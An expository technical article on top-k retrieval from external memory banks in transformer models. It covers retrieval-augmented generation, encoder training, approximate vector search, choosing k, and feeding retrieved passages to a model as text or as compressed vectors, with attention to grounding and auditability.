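# Top-k retrieval from an external memory bank in transformers: what it adds to grounding and what it costs in auditability

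## What is an external memory bank, and why give a transformer one?

An external memory bank is a store of information outside a language model that the model can use while it produces an answer. The model is nearly always a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The bank might hold all of Wikipedia, a company's internal manuals, or two years of one person's conversations with an assistant. In top-k retrieval, a search step picks the k entries that best match a question, with k often a small number like 5 or 10, and the model receives them together with the question. The broader practice of answering with retrieved material is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

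### Tokens, embeddings, attention and the context window

Transformers work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and training arranges these lists so that related pieces of text end up close together. *Memorizing Transformers* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) used a fairly small transformer with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and 1,024 numbers in each embedding. A separate network can also turn a 100-word passage into a single embedding. Passage embeddings make a memory bank searchable by meaning.

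The token embeddings go through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention moves information between tokens. For every token the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query q with the key k_i of each token i, turns the comparisons into weights a_i, and outputs the weighted average u of the values v_i:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad u = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

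d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the keys k_i are unrelated to the k in top-k. A token whose key matches the query well gets a large weight in the average. Attention therefore already behaves like a lookup, and much of the work on memory banks extends that lookup to more material than the model could otherwise handle.

The context window limits how many tokens the model can attend to at once. Attention compares every token's query with every other token's key, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *Memory-Augmented Transformers* (Omidi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this quadratic growth as the main constraint on window size. The window is also temporary, because the model keeps the current input's keys and values in a cache that disappears once it has finished responding (*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative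 Memory*, 2025).

### What the weights hold, and why that isn't enough

A transformer without a memory bank can still answer many factual questions. It draws on parametric memory, which is whatever it learned in training and holds in its weights, the billions of numbers that define the network. Part of this memory seems to be stored in the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) shows that such a layer has nearly the same mathematical form as a table of keys and values, except that training sets the entries and nobody can simply look up a row.

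When a transformer stores facts in its weights, a wrong one is hard to locate and correct. In his 2022 lecture *Representing and Using Knowledge in NLP*, Kelvin Guu gives the example of GPT-2 naming the rectum, rather than the ileum, as the part of the intestine that Crohn's disease most often affects. Researchers have tried to find and edit single facts, with mixed success. In one of Guu's examples, they changed the maker of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* from Sega to Microsoft, and the edited model then wrote about a new studio called Playdead, run by a former Microsoft employee. Guu says such edits also broke down after several in a row.

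Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) argue in *REALM* that knowledge in a model's weights is hard to locate, and that storing more of it means training an ever-larger network. An external bank keeps knowledge in separate entries that people can read, add or delete individually.

### One question, start to finish

The example question, "Who is the bad guy in Lord of the Rings?", comes from Guu's lecture. The numbers below come from the system that gave RAG its name, which *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) describes.

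1. **Store.** Lewis and colleagues took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut every article into 100-word passages. That gave 21 million entries.
2. **Embed.** A network turned each passage into an embedding. This happens once, ahead of time, and the embeddings go into an index.
3. **Score.** When the question arrives, a second network turns it into an embedding too, and the system scores passages by how well their embeddings match it. A passage that begins "The main antagonist is Sauron" can score high although it shares almost no words with the question.
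4. **Select.** The system keeps the k highest-scoring passages and ignores the rest. Lewis and colleagues trained with k at 5 or 10.
5. **Insert.** The system joins the text of the passage to the text of the question, one after the other, and feeds the result to the model.
6. **Answer.** The model generates "Sauron".

Lewis and colleagues paired the question with each passage separately and combined the predictions, while many later systems put all k passages into one long input. Either way, the answer depends heavily on steps 3 and 4. Guu's lecture also gives an example of failure, in which the search returns a passage about Lord of the Rings getting a bad review from IMDB and the model answers "IMDB".

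One can't skip the search and paste in the whole bank, because its 21 million passages of 100 words total 2.1 billion words, far more than any context window holds.

### Why people want this

The usual reason to give a transformer an external memory bank is that the world changes after training ends. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, built one index from each year's Wikipedia, and asked the same model, with its weights unchanged, questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?". With the 2016 index it got 70% of the 2016 leaders right, and with the 2018 index 68% of the 2018 leaders. When they mismatched the years, accuracy fell to 12% (2018 index, 2016 leaders) and 4% (2016 index, 2018 leaders). But a model that follows its bank this closely will also follow an outdated one.

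Another reason to add a memory bank is that a school or company may want a model that answers from its own private wiki, which changes all the time. Guu put the original GPT-3 training run at more than $12 million, which is too expensive to repeat for every school. A memory bank also gives the model a source to point to. Lewis and colleagues stressed that their memory was raw text, which people could read and edit.

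The bank takes up storage, and searching it slows down every answer. To address these drawbacks, *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) uses a model with access to retrieved evidence as a teacher, and trains a small add-on memory to reproduce the effect of that evidence without any search at answer time. The add-on turned 21% fewer of the base model's correct answers into wrong ones than an add-on trained to imitate a nearest-neighbour search. But knowledge stored in trained parameters doesn't come with a passage that a reader can check, so this approach loses part of the bank's appeal.

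### Text, soft tokens, cached keys and values

The entries described so far reach the model as readable words. This is text memory, which is what most people mean by RAG. Entries can also reach the model in two other ways, both using vectors.

A soft token is a vector placed in the input sequence where a word's embedding would normally go. It doesn't have to correspond to any word. A system can compress a long passage into a few soft tokens to save space in the context window, but nobody can read what those tokens contain.

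The other approach uses the attention cache. Wu and colleagues saved the keys and values a transformer had computed for earlier parts of a long document, and let one layer near the top of the network search the pairs from up to 262,000 tokens. For each token in the current stretch of text, that layer retrieved the 32 best-matching pairs and combined them with its ordinary attention.

Soft tokens and cached keys and values both count as latent memory, though surveys disagree on the labels. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates latent memory from parametric memory, whereas *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classifies key-value caches as parametric. Reserving "parametric" for the weights is clearer, because an operator can delete one cached vector without changing anything else, which is very hard to do with a fact in the weights.

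"Sparse" also has two unrelated meanings. In work on attention, it means that the model uses only a few entries out of many. *Human-inspired Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (2024) restricts the sums in the attention formula above to the k keys nearest the query, and argues that this approximates full attention. In search engines, "sparse" describes the vectors. A sparse vector has one slot for every word in the dictionary and zeros nearly everywhere, so it matches texts by the words they share, while a dense vector is a short embedding with few zeros. The system of Lewis and colleagues used dense vectors but selected sparsely, for example 10 passages out of 21 million.

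### Where the idea came from

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) traces nearest-neighbour memories back to some of the earliest work on neural networks. The modern line starts with *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, October 2014), which gave a model a memory it could write to and read from. In its toy task, the memory holds sentences such as "Joe picked up the milk", "Joe travelled to the office" and "Joe left the milk". Asked where the milk is now, the model scores every sentence and retrieves "Joe left the milk". It then searches again using the question and that sentence together, retrieves "Joe travelled to the office", and answers "office". The memory stored sentences as text because training kept changing the embeddings, so vectors saved earlier would have become outdated.

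In 2019 Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced kNN-LM, which puts nothing into the input at all. It finds stored contexts that resemble the current one, checks which word came next in each, and mixes those words into the model's own prediction. Storing text turned out to be a surprisingly good substitute for training on it. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with 3 billion tokens in its datastore, reached a perplexity of 13.73, against 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.)

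REALM and RAG appeared in 2020. REALM trained the search step by blanking out words in sentences and rewarding retrievals that helped fill the blanks. RAG joined an existing retriever to an existing text generator and tuned the two together. In 2022, *Memorizing Transformers* moved the lookup inside the network.

Since then, systems have increasingly written their own memory banks. An AI agent, a model that acts over many steps and often over many sessions, may save user preferences, past conversations and notes on what worked. Early systems such as MemoryBank and MemGPT appeared in 2023, and by 2025 and 2026 the literature was large enough to need several surveys. Hu and colleagues distinguish classical RAG, which consults a fixed collection, from agent memory, which changes as the agent works, though they admit that the distinction has blurred. Benchmarks have changed too. *LycheeMemory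 V2* (2026) cites LoCoMo and LongMemEval as evidence that keeping information isn't enough if the agent can't reconstruct and use it later.

A self-written bank also raises the question of who wrote each entry and on what basis, which Wikipedia passages mostly don't. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on persistent memory and found that the field puts more effort into accumulating and retrieving memory than into governing or repairing it. The paper gives the example of a months-old summary that overrides fresh evidence only because it scores higher in the search.

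### Grounding, auditability and three different questions

Grounding means basing an answer on supplied evidence that supports it. A grounded answer can still be false. For example, a model with the 2016 index might name a country's 2016 president when asked about 2018, after the president has changed. An answer can also be correct without being grounded. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the model of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

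Auditability is the ability of an outsider to establish afterwards which entries the model used, what those entries said and what effect they had. "Which entries did it use?" sounds like one question, but an auditor could mean three things by it:

- **What did the system retrieve?** A log can settle this, if the system kept one.
- **What did the answer cite?** Anyone can see this from the answer, but a citation is only more output from the model. It may point to a passage that doesn't support the statement, or to one that played no part in producing it.
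- **What changed the answer?** No log of retrieved entries can settle this. The direct way to find out is to remove an entry, run the model again and see whether the answer differs.

A retrieved passage can support a sentence but influence it less than it appears to. Lewis and colleagues had their model write a quiz clue about Hemingway from five retrieved passages, and tracked which passage carried the most weight for each token. The passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* mattered when the model produced "Sun", but the weights evened out for the rest of the title. When they gave the opening words to the same kind of generator without retrieval, it also completed the title. A citation to that passage would be correct, even though most of the title would have come from the model's parameters. This is one example, and they treat it as suggestive.

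*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also stresses the opposite case, in which "a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing." It therefore separates the record of what influenced an agent from the record of what supports its conclusions. With text memory, an auditor who has the log can at least read each entry and judge whether it supports the answer. When the memory is latent, the log is a list of vectors, and the auditor can rerun the model without one of them but can't read its content.

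## How are the k entries chosen?

The score that decides which entries a retrieval system keeps is usually the inner product of two embeddings: multiply the two lists of numbers position by position and add up the results. For a query embedding q and an entry embedding x_i, each d numbers long, that gives

$$q \cdot x_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} q_j x_{ij}$$

Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions count:

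$$\cos(q, x_i) = \frac{q \cdot x_i}{\|q\|\,\|x_i\|}$$

Writing s for whichever score the system uses, the set of the k highest-scoring entries out of N is

$$T_k(q) = \underset{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}}{\operatorname{arg\,top}\text{-}k}\; s(q, x_i)$$

### A worked example

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how selection works. The four entries below all have length 1, so the inner product and the cosine are the same.

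| Entry | Embedding | Score for query (0.8, 0.6) | Score for query (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| D | (-1, 0) | -0.8 | -0.6 |

With k = 2, the query (0.8, 0.6) retrieves B and A, and the query (0.6, 0.8) retrieves B and C. As the query turns from the first position to the second, the scores of A and C change gradually, but the selection stays at B and A until about (0.71, 0.71), where A and C tie. Just past that point, C replaces A. So the model can receive different passages for two phrasings of the same question whose embeddings differ only slightly.

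When vectors differ in length, inner product and cosine similarity can rank them differently. If A were (2, 0), its inner product with (0.8, 0.6) would be 1.6 and it would beat B, although its cosine would still be 0.8. Some systems avoid this by scaling every vector to length 1 before storing it. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes an "embedding contract" between the two halves of a retrieval system. The encoder's designers train it so that distances match the task, and the search software finds the nearest vectors under the agreed measure. The software has no way to check whether those vectors are relevant.

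### Training the encoders

Encoders learn from examples to place a question close to the passages that answer it. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained the retriever that Lewis and colleagues later built RAG on. Its question encoder and passage encoder each produce 768 numbers.

Each training example has a question q, a passage p⁺ that answers it, and n passages p⁻ that don't. The training minimises a contrastive loss:

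$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,\,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,\,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s(q,\,p_j^-)}}$$

Suppose B is the right passage for the query (0.8, 0.6) and A, C and D are wrong. The fraction is then 2.61 / 7.11, or 0.37, and the loss is 1.0. Training raises B's score and lowers the others, pushing hardest on the wrong passages that score highest. Here the push on A is about five times the push on D. A wrong passage that already has a low score changes the encoders very little, so the choice of wrong passages matters a lot.

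Karpukhin and colleagues tested how the choice of wrong passages in training affects retrieval on Natural Questions. They measured the share of questions for which at least one of the top five passages contained the answer. They first trained in batches of 128 questions, using the right passages for the other 127 as each question's wrong passages. This adds almost no computation, because the encoder has already embedded those passages, and it gave 55.8%. They then added one "hard negative" per question, a passage that shares many words with the question but lacks the answer. They found these with BM25, the standard formula for ranking texts by keyword matches. Accuracy rose to 65.8%, and a second hard negative per question didn't help further.

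Later work drew hard negatives from the dense retriever itself. *Neural Passage Retrieval with Improved Negative Contrast* (2020) describes one such method, ANCE, which finds them by searching an index of the bank that is updated periodically during training. But a high-scoring passage that isn't labeled as correct may still answer the question, and training would then wrongly lower its score. *RocketQA* (2020) addresses this by "denoising" the hard negatives with a slower network that processes the question and passage together.

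### Why the cut-off blocks training

The contrastive loss needs examples in which a person or a rule has marked the right passage. Many datasets have only questions and answers, so researchers would like to train the retriever on whether the final answer is correct, but the top-k step makes this difficult.

Training adjusts each parameter according to a gradient, which measures how much the error would change if that parameter moved by a tiny amount. In the worked example, a tiny move of the query (0.8, 0.6) leaves the selection at B and A, so the gradient contains no information about whether C might have been a better choice than A. At the tie, the selection changes abruptly, so it has no gradient there either.

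Guu and colleagues and Lewis and colleagues got round this by turning the scores into weights. The system converts the scores of the retrieved passages z into probabilities p(z|x) for the input x, has the model predict the answer y from each passage separately, and adds up the predictions:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in T_k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z, x)$$

The scores now affect the result smoothly, so the gradient can reach the retriever. Guu and colleagues worked out what it does there. Each training step changes the score of passage z in proportion to

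$$r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid z, x)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x)$$

Suppose the system retrieves passage E with weight 0.7 and passage F with weight 0.3. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 with E and 0.6 with F, so the combined probability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. Then r is -0.42 for E and +0.42 for F, so E's score goes down and F's goes up without anyone marking F as the right passage.

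The gradient only works within the retrieved set. Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, point out that it reweights the chosen items without directly teaching the model which items to choose. Other passages can still move up as a side effect, because they share an encoder and each update shifts them a little.

Training the retriever also makes its index stale, because the stored embeddings come from an older version of the encoder. Guu and colleagues ran a second job that re-embedded all the documents every several hundred training steps. Lewis and colleagues froze the passage encoder and the index, trained only the question encoder and the generator, and found that they didn't need the refresh.

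Training the retriever also has a cold-start problem. If its initial embeddings are poor, it returns unrelated passages, the model learns to ignore them, and the retriever gets no useful gradient to improve. Guu and colleagues avoided this by first training the retriever on a simpler task, finding the document that a given sentence came from.

Training the retriever and the answering model jointly isn't clearly worth the extra effort. Karpukhin and colleagues' system answered 39.8% of Natural Questions correctly with joint training and 41.5% when they trained the two separately. But those questions came with marked passages, and the case for joint training is strongest where such marks don't exist.

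### Other ways round the gradient problem

The straight-through estimator, which takes little compute, uses the hard top-k selection to produce the answer but treats the selection as soft when calculating the gradient. *CLaRa* (2025) trains its retriever and generator together this way. Because the gradient belongs to a slightly different function from the one the system runs, it can point in the wrong direction.

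Zhong, Lei and Chen (2022), in *Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation*, use other text in the same training batch as the model's memory, so the gradient reaches every memory entry. The model searches the large bank for the top k entries only at test time. On Wikipedia text, it reached a perplexity of 15.41, against 16.23 for kNN-LM with an added cache of recent text.

One can also train the selection by reward, as in reinforcement learning. Gong and colleagues have the system draw a set I of k items at random, with higher-scoring items more likely, and look at the loss ℓ that results. They update the selection parameters θ with

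$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\big[\lambda\,(\ell(I) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(I) + \nabla_\theta\, \ell(I)\big]$$

where π(I) is the probability of drawing the set I, and b is the average loss on the other examples in the batch. The left-hand term makes a set more likely if it did better than b, and less likely if it did worse. It also lets the system learn from items that a strict top-k would never have tried. The right-hand term adjusts the weights within the set, much as REALM does.

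The reward term is noisy because a set can do well by luck, and the factor λ reduces its weight. Gong and colleagues found that the best λ lay between 0 and 1 and tended to be small. They tested the method on question answering and on predicting Wikipedia text, with language models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. It beat every alternative whether the selector had 8, 16 or 32 candidates. These pools are small, though, and BM25 had already picked the candidates from Wikipedia, so the method trains only the last stage of selection and does not change the search through millions of passages.

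Training a selector with rewards can take a lot of compute. For each question, the selector in *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) draws 8 sets of 5 documents from 25 candidates, and the generator answers 10 times from each set, for a total of 80 answers per question in one round of training. The reward favours sets from which the generator succeeds about half the time, so the selector doesn't just learn to find the easiest evidence.

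### Searching a large bank

Exact search compares the query with every entry. Karpukhin and colleagues used 21 million Wikipedia passages, each represented by 768 numbers, so an exact search for one question takes about 16 billion multiplications. Some methods speed up exact search in low dimensions, but Douze and colleagues note that they bring no speedup in high dimensions. Large banks therefore use approximate search, which may miss some of the true top k.

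An inverted file is one of the standard methods. Before any query arrives, the system groups the entries into C clusters of nearby vectors and records the centre of each cluster. It then compares a query with the C centres and searches only the P nearest clusters. If all clusters are the same size, the number of comparisons is

$$C + P \cdot \frac{N}{C}$$

which is smallest when C = √(PN). With 21 million entries and 16 clusters searched, the best C is about 18,000, and a query needs about 37,000 comparisons instead of 21 million. Real clusters are uneven, so this is only a rough guide. The search also misses any entry that lies just across the border in a cluster it didn't visit.

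Product quantization makes the vectors themselves smaller. It cuts each vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the index of the most similar item in a codebook, which is a list of typical pieces. A codebook usually has 256 items, so each index takes one byte. In *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026), for example, one byte stands for 16 numbers, which would otherwise take 64 bytes. Comparisons also get faster. The system multiplies each piece of the query with its 256 codebook items once, stores the results in a table, and scores an entry by adding up one table value per piece. However, different vectors can end up with the same code, and the search can't distinguish them.

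Graph methods link each entry to some of its neighbours, and a search starts at one entry and keeps moving to whichever neighbour is closest to the query. Karpukhin and colleagues used a graph index called HNSW, and their server processed 995 questions per second, returning the top 100 passages for each. Embedding the passages took 8.8 hours on 8 GPUs and building the index took another 8.5 hours, whereas building a keyword index took about 30 minutes.

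### The CompactDS index

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) combine these methods at web scale in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*. Their memory bank, CompactDS, has 380 billion words in 1.9 billion passages. An embedding of 768 numbers at 4 bytes each takes 3,072 bytes, so the embeddings for all the passages need over 5 TB, far more than the RAM of an ordinary server.

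Lyu and colleagues combined an inverted file with product quantization. They split each vector into 256 pieces of three numbers and stored each piece in one byte, which shrinks an embedding from 3,072 bytes to 256. The index fits into 456 GB of RAM. A version with 64 pieces takes 125 GB but lowered average benchmark scores by about one point.

To recover some of the lost accuracy, the system uses the compressed index only to shortlist between 100 and 1,000 passages, then reads uncompressed embeddings for those passages from disk and scores them exactly. The embeddings on disk can come from a different encoder, and Lyu and colleagues used a much larger one that produces 4,096 numbers per passage. Most of the benefit seems to come from this larger encoder, because exact rescoring with the original encoder barely changed the benchmark scores. Rescoring cannot recover a passage that the compressed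 index leaves off the shortlist.

### How much does approximation matter?

The usual measure of approximate search is recall@k, the share of the true k nearest entries that the search returns. Lyu and colleagues compared their compressed index with exact search on two parts of the bank and found a recall@10 of 0.82 for mathematics and 0.80 for academic papers, so the index missed about two of the ten nearest passages.

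Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, argue that missing some of the true nearest entries hardly matters for the quality of answers. In their experiments they lowered recall from 1.0 to 0.4 by swapping true nearest passages for others almost as close to the query. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the grade a language model gave the answers stayed between 8.66 and 8.73 out of 10. Grades on the other four datasets were about as stable. This is good evidence for banks in which many passages contain similar information, but weaker evidence for a bank in which only one entry holds the answer, such as a store of one person's appointments, where the next-closest entry may be useless. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis also cite earlier work in which systems with similar average recall gave noticeably different answers, because some did badly on a minority of hard queries.

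Approximate search also makes retrieval harder to audit. Building the index involves a training step, and Lyu and colleagues warn that two builds from the same data may return different passages. They recommend exact search for anyone who wants to reproduce their results exactly. So even an auditor with the whole memory bank and the question can't be sure which passages the model received, unless the operator kept the original index or a log.

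### Reranking

The encoders compress each passage into a single vector before the question is known, which limits what a search can find. A reranker processes the question and a passage together, so attention can compare them word by word. It is slower because nothing can be computed in advance, and running it on 21 million passages for each question isn't practical, so systems use it only on a shortlist. In the setup of Gong and colleagues, for example, BM25 first narrows the bank to 32 passages, and the reranker picks k of those.

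The language model can also be the reranker. Lyu and colleagues prompted the model to rate how helpful each passage was and kept the highest-rated ones. This helped on some benchmarks, but not on competition mathematics.

They also tested how much a perfect reranker could gain. For each of 100 candidates p they measured how far the passage raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer a:

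$$P(a \mid p, q) - P(a \mid q)$$

The three best passages by this measure more than doubled the average gain over using no retrieval. Such a reranker can't be deployed because it requires the answer in advance, but the result suggests that the search had often already found useful passages that the later stages failed to select.

### Choosing k

A larger k makes the retrieved set more likely to include the right entry. For Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues found the answer in the top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions and in the top 100 for 85.4%. But the model also has to find the answer among the other passages, and its final accuracy depends much less on k. The best accuracy they reported was 41.5%, with k = 50, compared with 40.8% with k = 10.

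In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the gains levelled off at k = 10. Beyond that, results fell sharply on the two benchmarks that required step-by-step reasoning, because the model began to return blank answers. The best k depends on the model and the length of the passages, so neither finding gives a value that works everywhere. Lewis and colleagues tried different values on held-out questions and kept the best.

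A fixed k also forces the system to return k entries even when the bank has nothing on the subject. Guu and colleagues added an empty "null document" to the retrieved set, so the model could put its weight there when it needed no evidence. *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) drops the fixed number and keeps every passage with a positive estimated value. Training penalizes the selector if the generator still answers correctly without the passages the selector rated highly, so the selector learns to prefer passages that the answer depends on.

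A simpler option is to return every entry whose score passes a threshold, which Faiss also supports. But Douze and colleagues note that compression distorts distances, so a threshold that works for the original vectors may need adjusting for the compressed ones.

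## How do the chosen entries enter the model?

After the search picks k entries, the system can put them in the network's input, as text or as vectors, or add them inside the network or at its output.

### Text in front of the question

The simplest method, which the Lord of the Rings example used, joins the retrieved passages and the question into one string, often with an instruction to answer from the passages. If D is the retrieved text, q the question, ⊕ means "followed by" and Emb looks up the embedding of each token, the network receives

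$$\mathrm{Emb}(D \oplus q)$$

which has |D| + |q| positions. The network treats passage tokens and question tokens in the same way, so only wording and position mark the passages as evidence.

Adding the entries to the input as text needs no training and works with any language model, including those available only over the internet. The operator can also save the exact input. The drawback is that the input gets longer. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *ElasticMem* that each entry takes up space in proportion to its number of tokens, even if only one sentence in it matters. Long inputs also delay the answer, because the model must process the whole input before it can produce the first word. Guo, Zhang and Ren (2026) measured this delay in *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* with Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. On one GPU handling eight questions at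 a time, the first token took 0.37 seconds with 5 retrieved documents and 4.8 seconds with 30.

### Question-and-answer pairs as vectors

One early way to avoid this reading time was to store facts as vectors that a model could use directly. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *An Efficient Memory-Augmented Transformer for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built such a system and named it EMAT. Its bank holds millions of short question-and-answer pairs that another model had generated from Wikipedia. EMAT itself extends T5-base, a small transformer with an encoder that processes the question and a decoder that writes the answer. It works as follows:

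1. Ahead of time, the encoder processes each stored question and each stored answer. The system saves vectors from its middle layers, the question's as a key and the answer's as a value.
2. When a user asks something, the third layer of the encoder produces a query, and an ordinary processor searches for the keys with the highest inner product.
3. The GPU meanwhile continues with the next layers. In the version designed for slow searches, the retrieved keys enter at layer 10, in front of the question's own vectors.
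4. One layer later, the system adds each retrieved value to the position of its key. The rest of the network then processes question and memory together.

The stored vectors are useful only if they contain the facts and the model can extract them. Wu, Zhao and colleagues therefore first trained the model to rebuild each stored question from its key and each answer from its value, and to answer questions using ten retrieved pairs. Without this initial training, the finished system answered 27.1% of Natural Questions correctly, hardly better than T5-base with no memory.

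EMAT raised T5-base's accuracy from 25.8% to 44.3%, counting only answers that exactly matched the reference, and reduced its speed from 1,600 questions per second to 1,000. FiD, which uses the same T5-base but reads 20 to 100 Wikipedia passages as text, scored 48.2% and answered 3.7 questions per second. Using vectors instead of text therefore made EMAT more than 200 times faster than FiD, with accuracy about four points lower. The accuracy gap was wider on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where EMAT scored 44.4% and FiD 65.0%.

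The bank also covers the test questions well, because the model that wrote its question-and-answer pairs had trained on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. On WebQuestions, which that model had not trained on, EMAT's gain over T5-base was 10 points instead of 18.5. The memory also needs about 300 GB of RAM.

### Passages as soft tokens

Later systems kept whole passages in the bank and gave them to an existing language model as soft tokens. These systems differ mainly in how many vectors they make from each passage and which network makes them.

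Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *xRAG*, reused the embedding that the search had already computed. A small added network W converts the passage's embedding E to the size and form of the language model's own token embeddings, and the input becomes

$$W(E) \oplus \mathrm{Emb}(q)$$

with 1 + |q| positions. W has two layers and amounts to 0.46% of the parameters of Mistral-7B. It is the only part that they trained.

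*REFRAG* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cuts the retrieved text into chunks of 8, 16 or 32 tokens. A small encoder makes one vector from each chunk, and a projection fits the vectors to the main model, usually LLaMA-2-7B.

Guo and colleagues used the language model itself as the compressor, with a small set of added weights. Their system, DEX-Comp, appends one special token to the document for every 16 tokens of text, runs the model, and keeps the last layer's vectors at the special positions. Since these positions come last, attention can carry information to them from anywhere in the document. DEX-Comp compresses each document once, before any question arrives, and repeats this only when the document changes. But this means the compression can't be tailored to the details a later question will need.

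Suppose that the search returns five passages of 256 tokens each. The space they take in the input is:

| Form of the passages | Positions per passage | Positions for five passages |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 256 | 1,280 |
| One vector per 16 tokens (REFRAG, DEX-Comp) | 16 | 80 |
| One vector per 128 tokens (a smaller DEX-Comp) | 2 | 10 |
| One vector per passage (xRAG) | 1 | 5 |

Soft tokens take less space than text in the input but more on disk. A vector for Mistral-7B has 4,096 numbers, so at two bytes per number the 16 vectors for one passage take about 131 KB, while the text takes about 1 KB. For a bank of 21 million passages, that is 2.8 TB of vectors against roughly 20 GB of text. xRAG mostly avoids this extra storage because it reuses the embeddings that the search already needs, though an operator who compresses the search index would still have to keep the full embeddings.

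### Training a model to use the vectors

A language model has only received word embeddings, so it can't use soft tokens without some training. A common first step is to train it to reproduce the passage, which Cheng and colleagues had it do from a single vector. When they left this step out, the Mistral version's average score on four question sets fell from 44.6 to 39.0.

Lin and colleagues also began with reconstruction, keeping the main model frozen and training only the encoder and the projection. Training on many chunks at once didn't work, so they started with a single chunk and gradually added more. They then unfroze the main model and trained it to predict the next paragraph of books and scientific papers from compressed context, using 20 billion tokens of text.

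Another method is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The teacher reads the passages as text, the student gets the vectors e₁ to e_k, and training reduces the difference between their probabilities for the answer r:

$$L = D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(r \mid D, q)\;\|\;P_{\text{student}}(r \mid e_1,\dots,e_k, q)\big)$$

The student then also learns the teacher's mistakes. Guo and colleagues therefore used distillation only for questions the teacher had answered correctly. For the others they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the student whenever its answer contained the correct one. In a test with 30 documents, ordinary distillation reached an average accuracy of 64.8%. Leaving out the teacher's mistakes raised it to 67.8%, and the reinforcement learning raised it to 72.0%.

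### How much time the vectors save

Since the cost of attention grows with the square of the input length, one might expect an input 16 times shorter to be 256 times faster to process. But much of a transformer's work grows only in proportion to the length. Lin and colleagues estimate the time to the first token as proportional to 6ds + s², where s is the number of context tokens and d the size of the model's internal vectors. With c tokens per vector, the speed-up is then

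$$\frac{6ds + s^2}{6ds/c + s^2/c^2}$$

For LLaMA-2-7B, d is 4,096. Replacing the example's 1,280 tokens with 80 vectors should produce the first token about 17 times faster, and compressing 16,384 tokens by the same ratio should produce it about 26 times faster.

The measured gains are smaller. With 16,384 tokens and 16 tokens per vector, REFRAG produced its first token 16.5 times faster when the chunk vectors were ready in advance and 8.6 times faster when it computed them on the spot. The paper's best-known figure, 30.85 times, requires 32 tokens per vector. In a more ordinary test with ten retrieved passages, the gain was 5.26 times. DEX-Comp produced its first token 4.4 times faster with 5 documents and 23.7 times faster with 30, not counting the earlier compression of the documents. Cheng and colleagues replaced only one passage of about 175 tokens and reduced the GPU time for a batch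 of questions by a factor of 1.64.

Lin and colleagues say the 30.85-fold gain comes with no loss in perplexity, but at that setting REFRAG matches an earlier compression method called CEPE, and full text still does better. They report the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. In predicting the next 512 tokens of a scientific paper, the model scored 1.075 with 2,048 tokens of context as text and 1.526 with no context. REFRAG scored 1.157 with 16 tokens per vector and 1.215 with 32, so the vectors kept about 82% and 69% of the benefit of the context.

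### How accurate the answers are

Cheng and colleagues tested their single vector with one retrieved passage on six knowledge tasks, without changing the language model. With Mistral-7B, the average score was 36.5 without retrieval, 43.6 with the passage as text and 42.5 with the vector. With Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, the vector scored slightly higher than the text, 46.9 to 46.2. One reason is that the text turned about a quarter of previously correct answers into wrong ones, and the vector did this less often. But the vector also corrected fewer wrong answers, and it scored well below the text on tasks that require reasoning over the passage. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several places, Mistral scored 38.8 with text and 34.1 with the vector.

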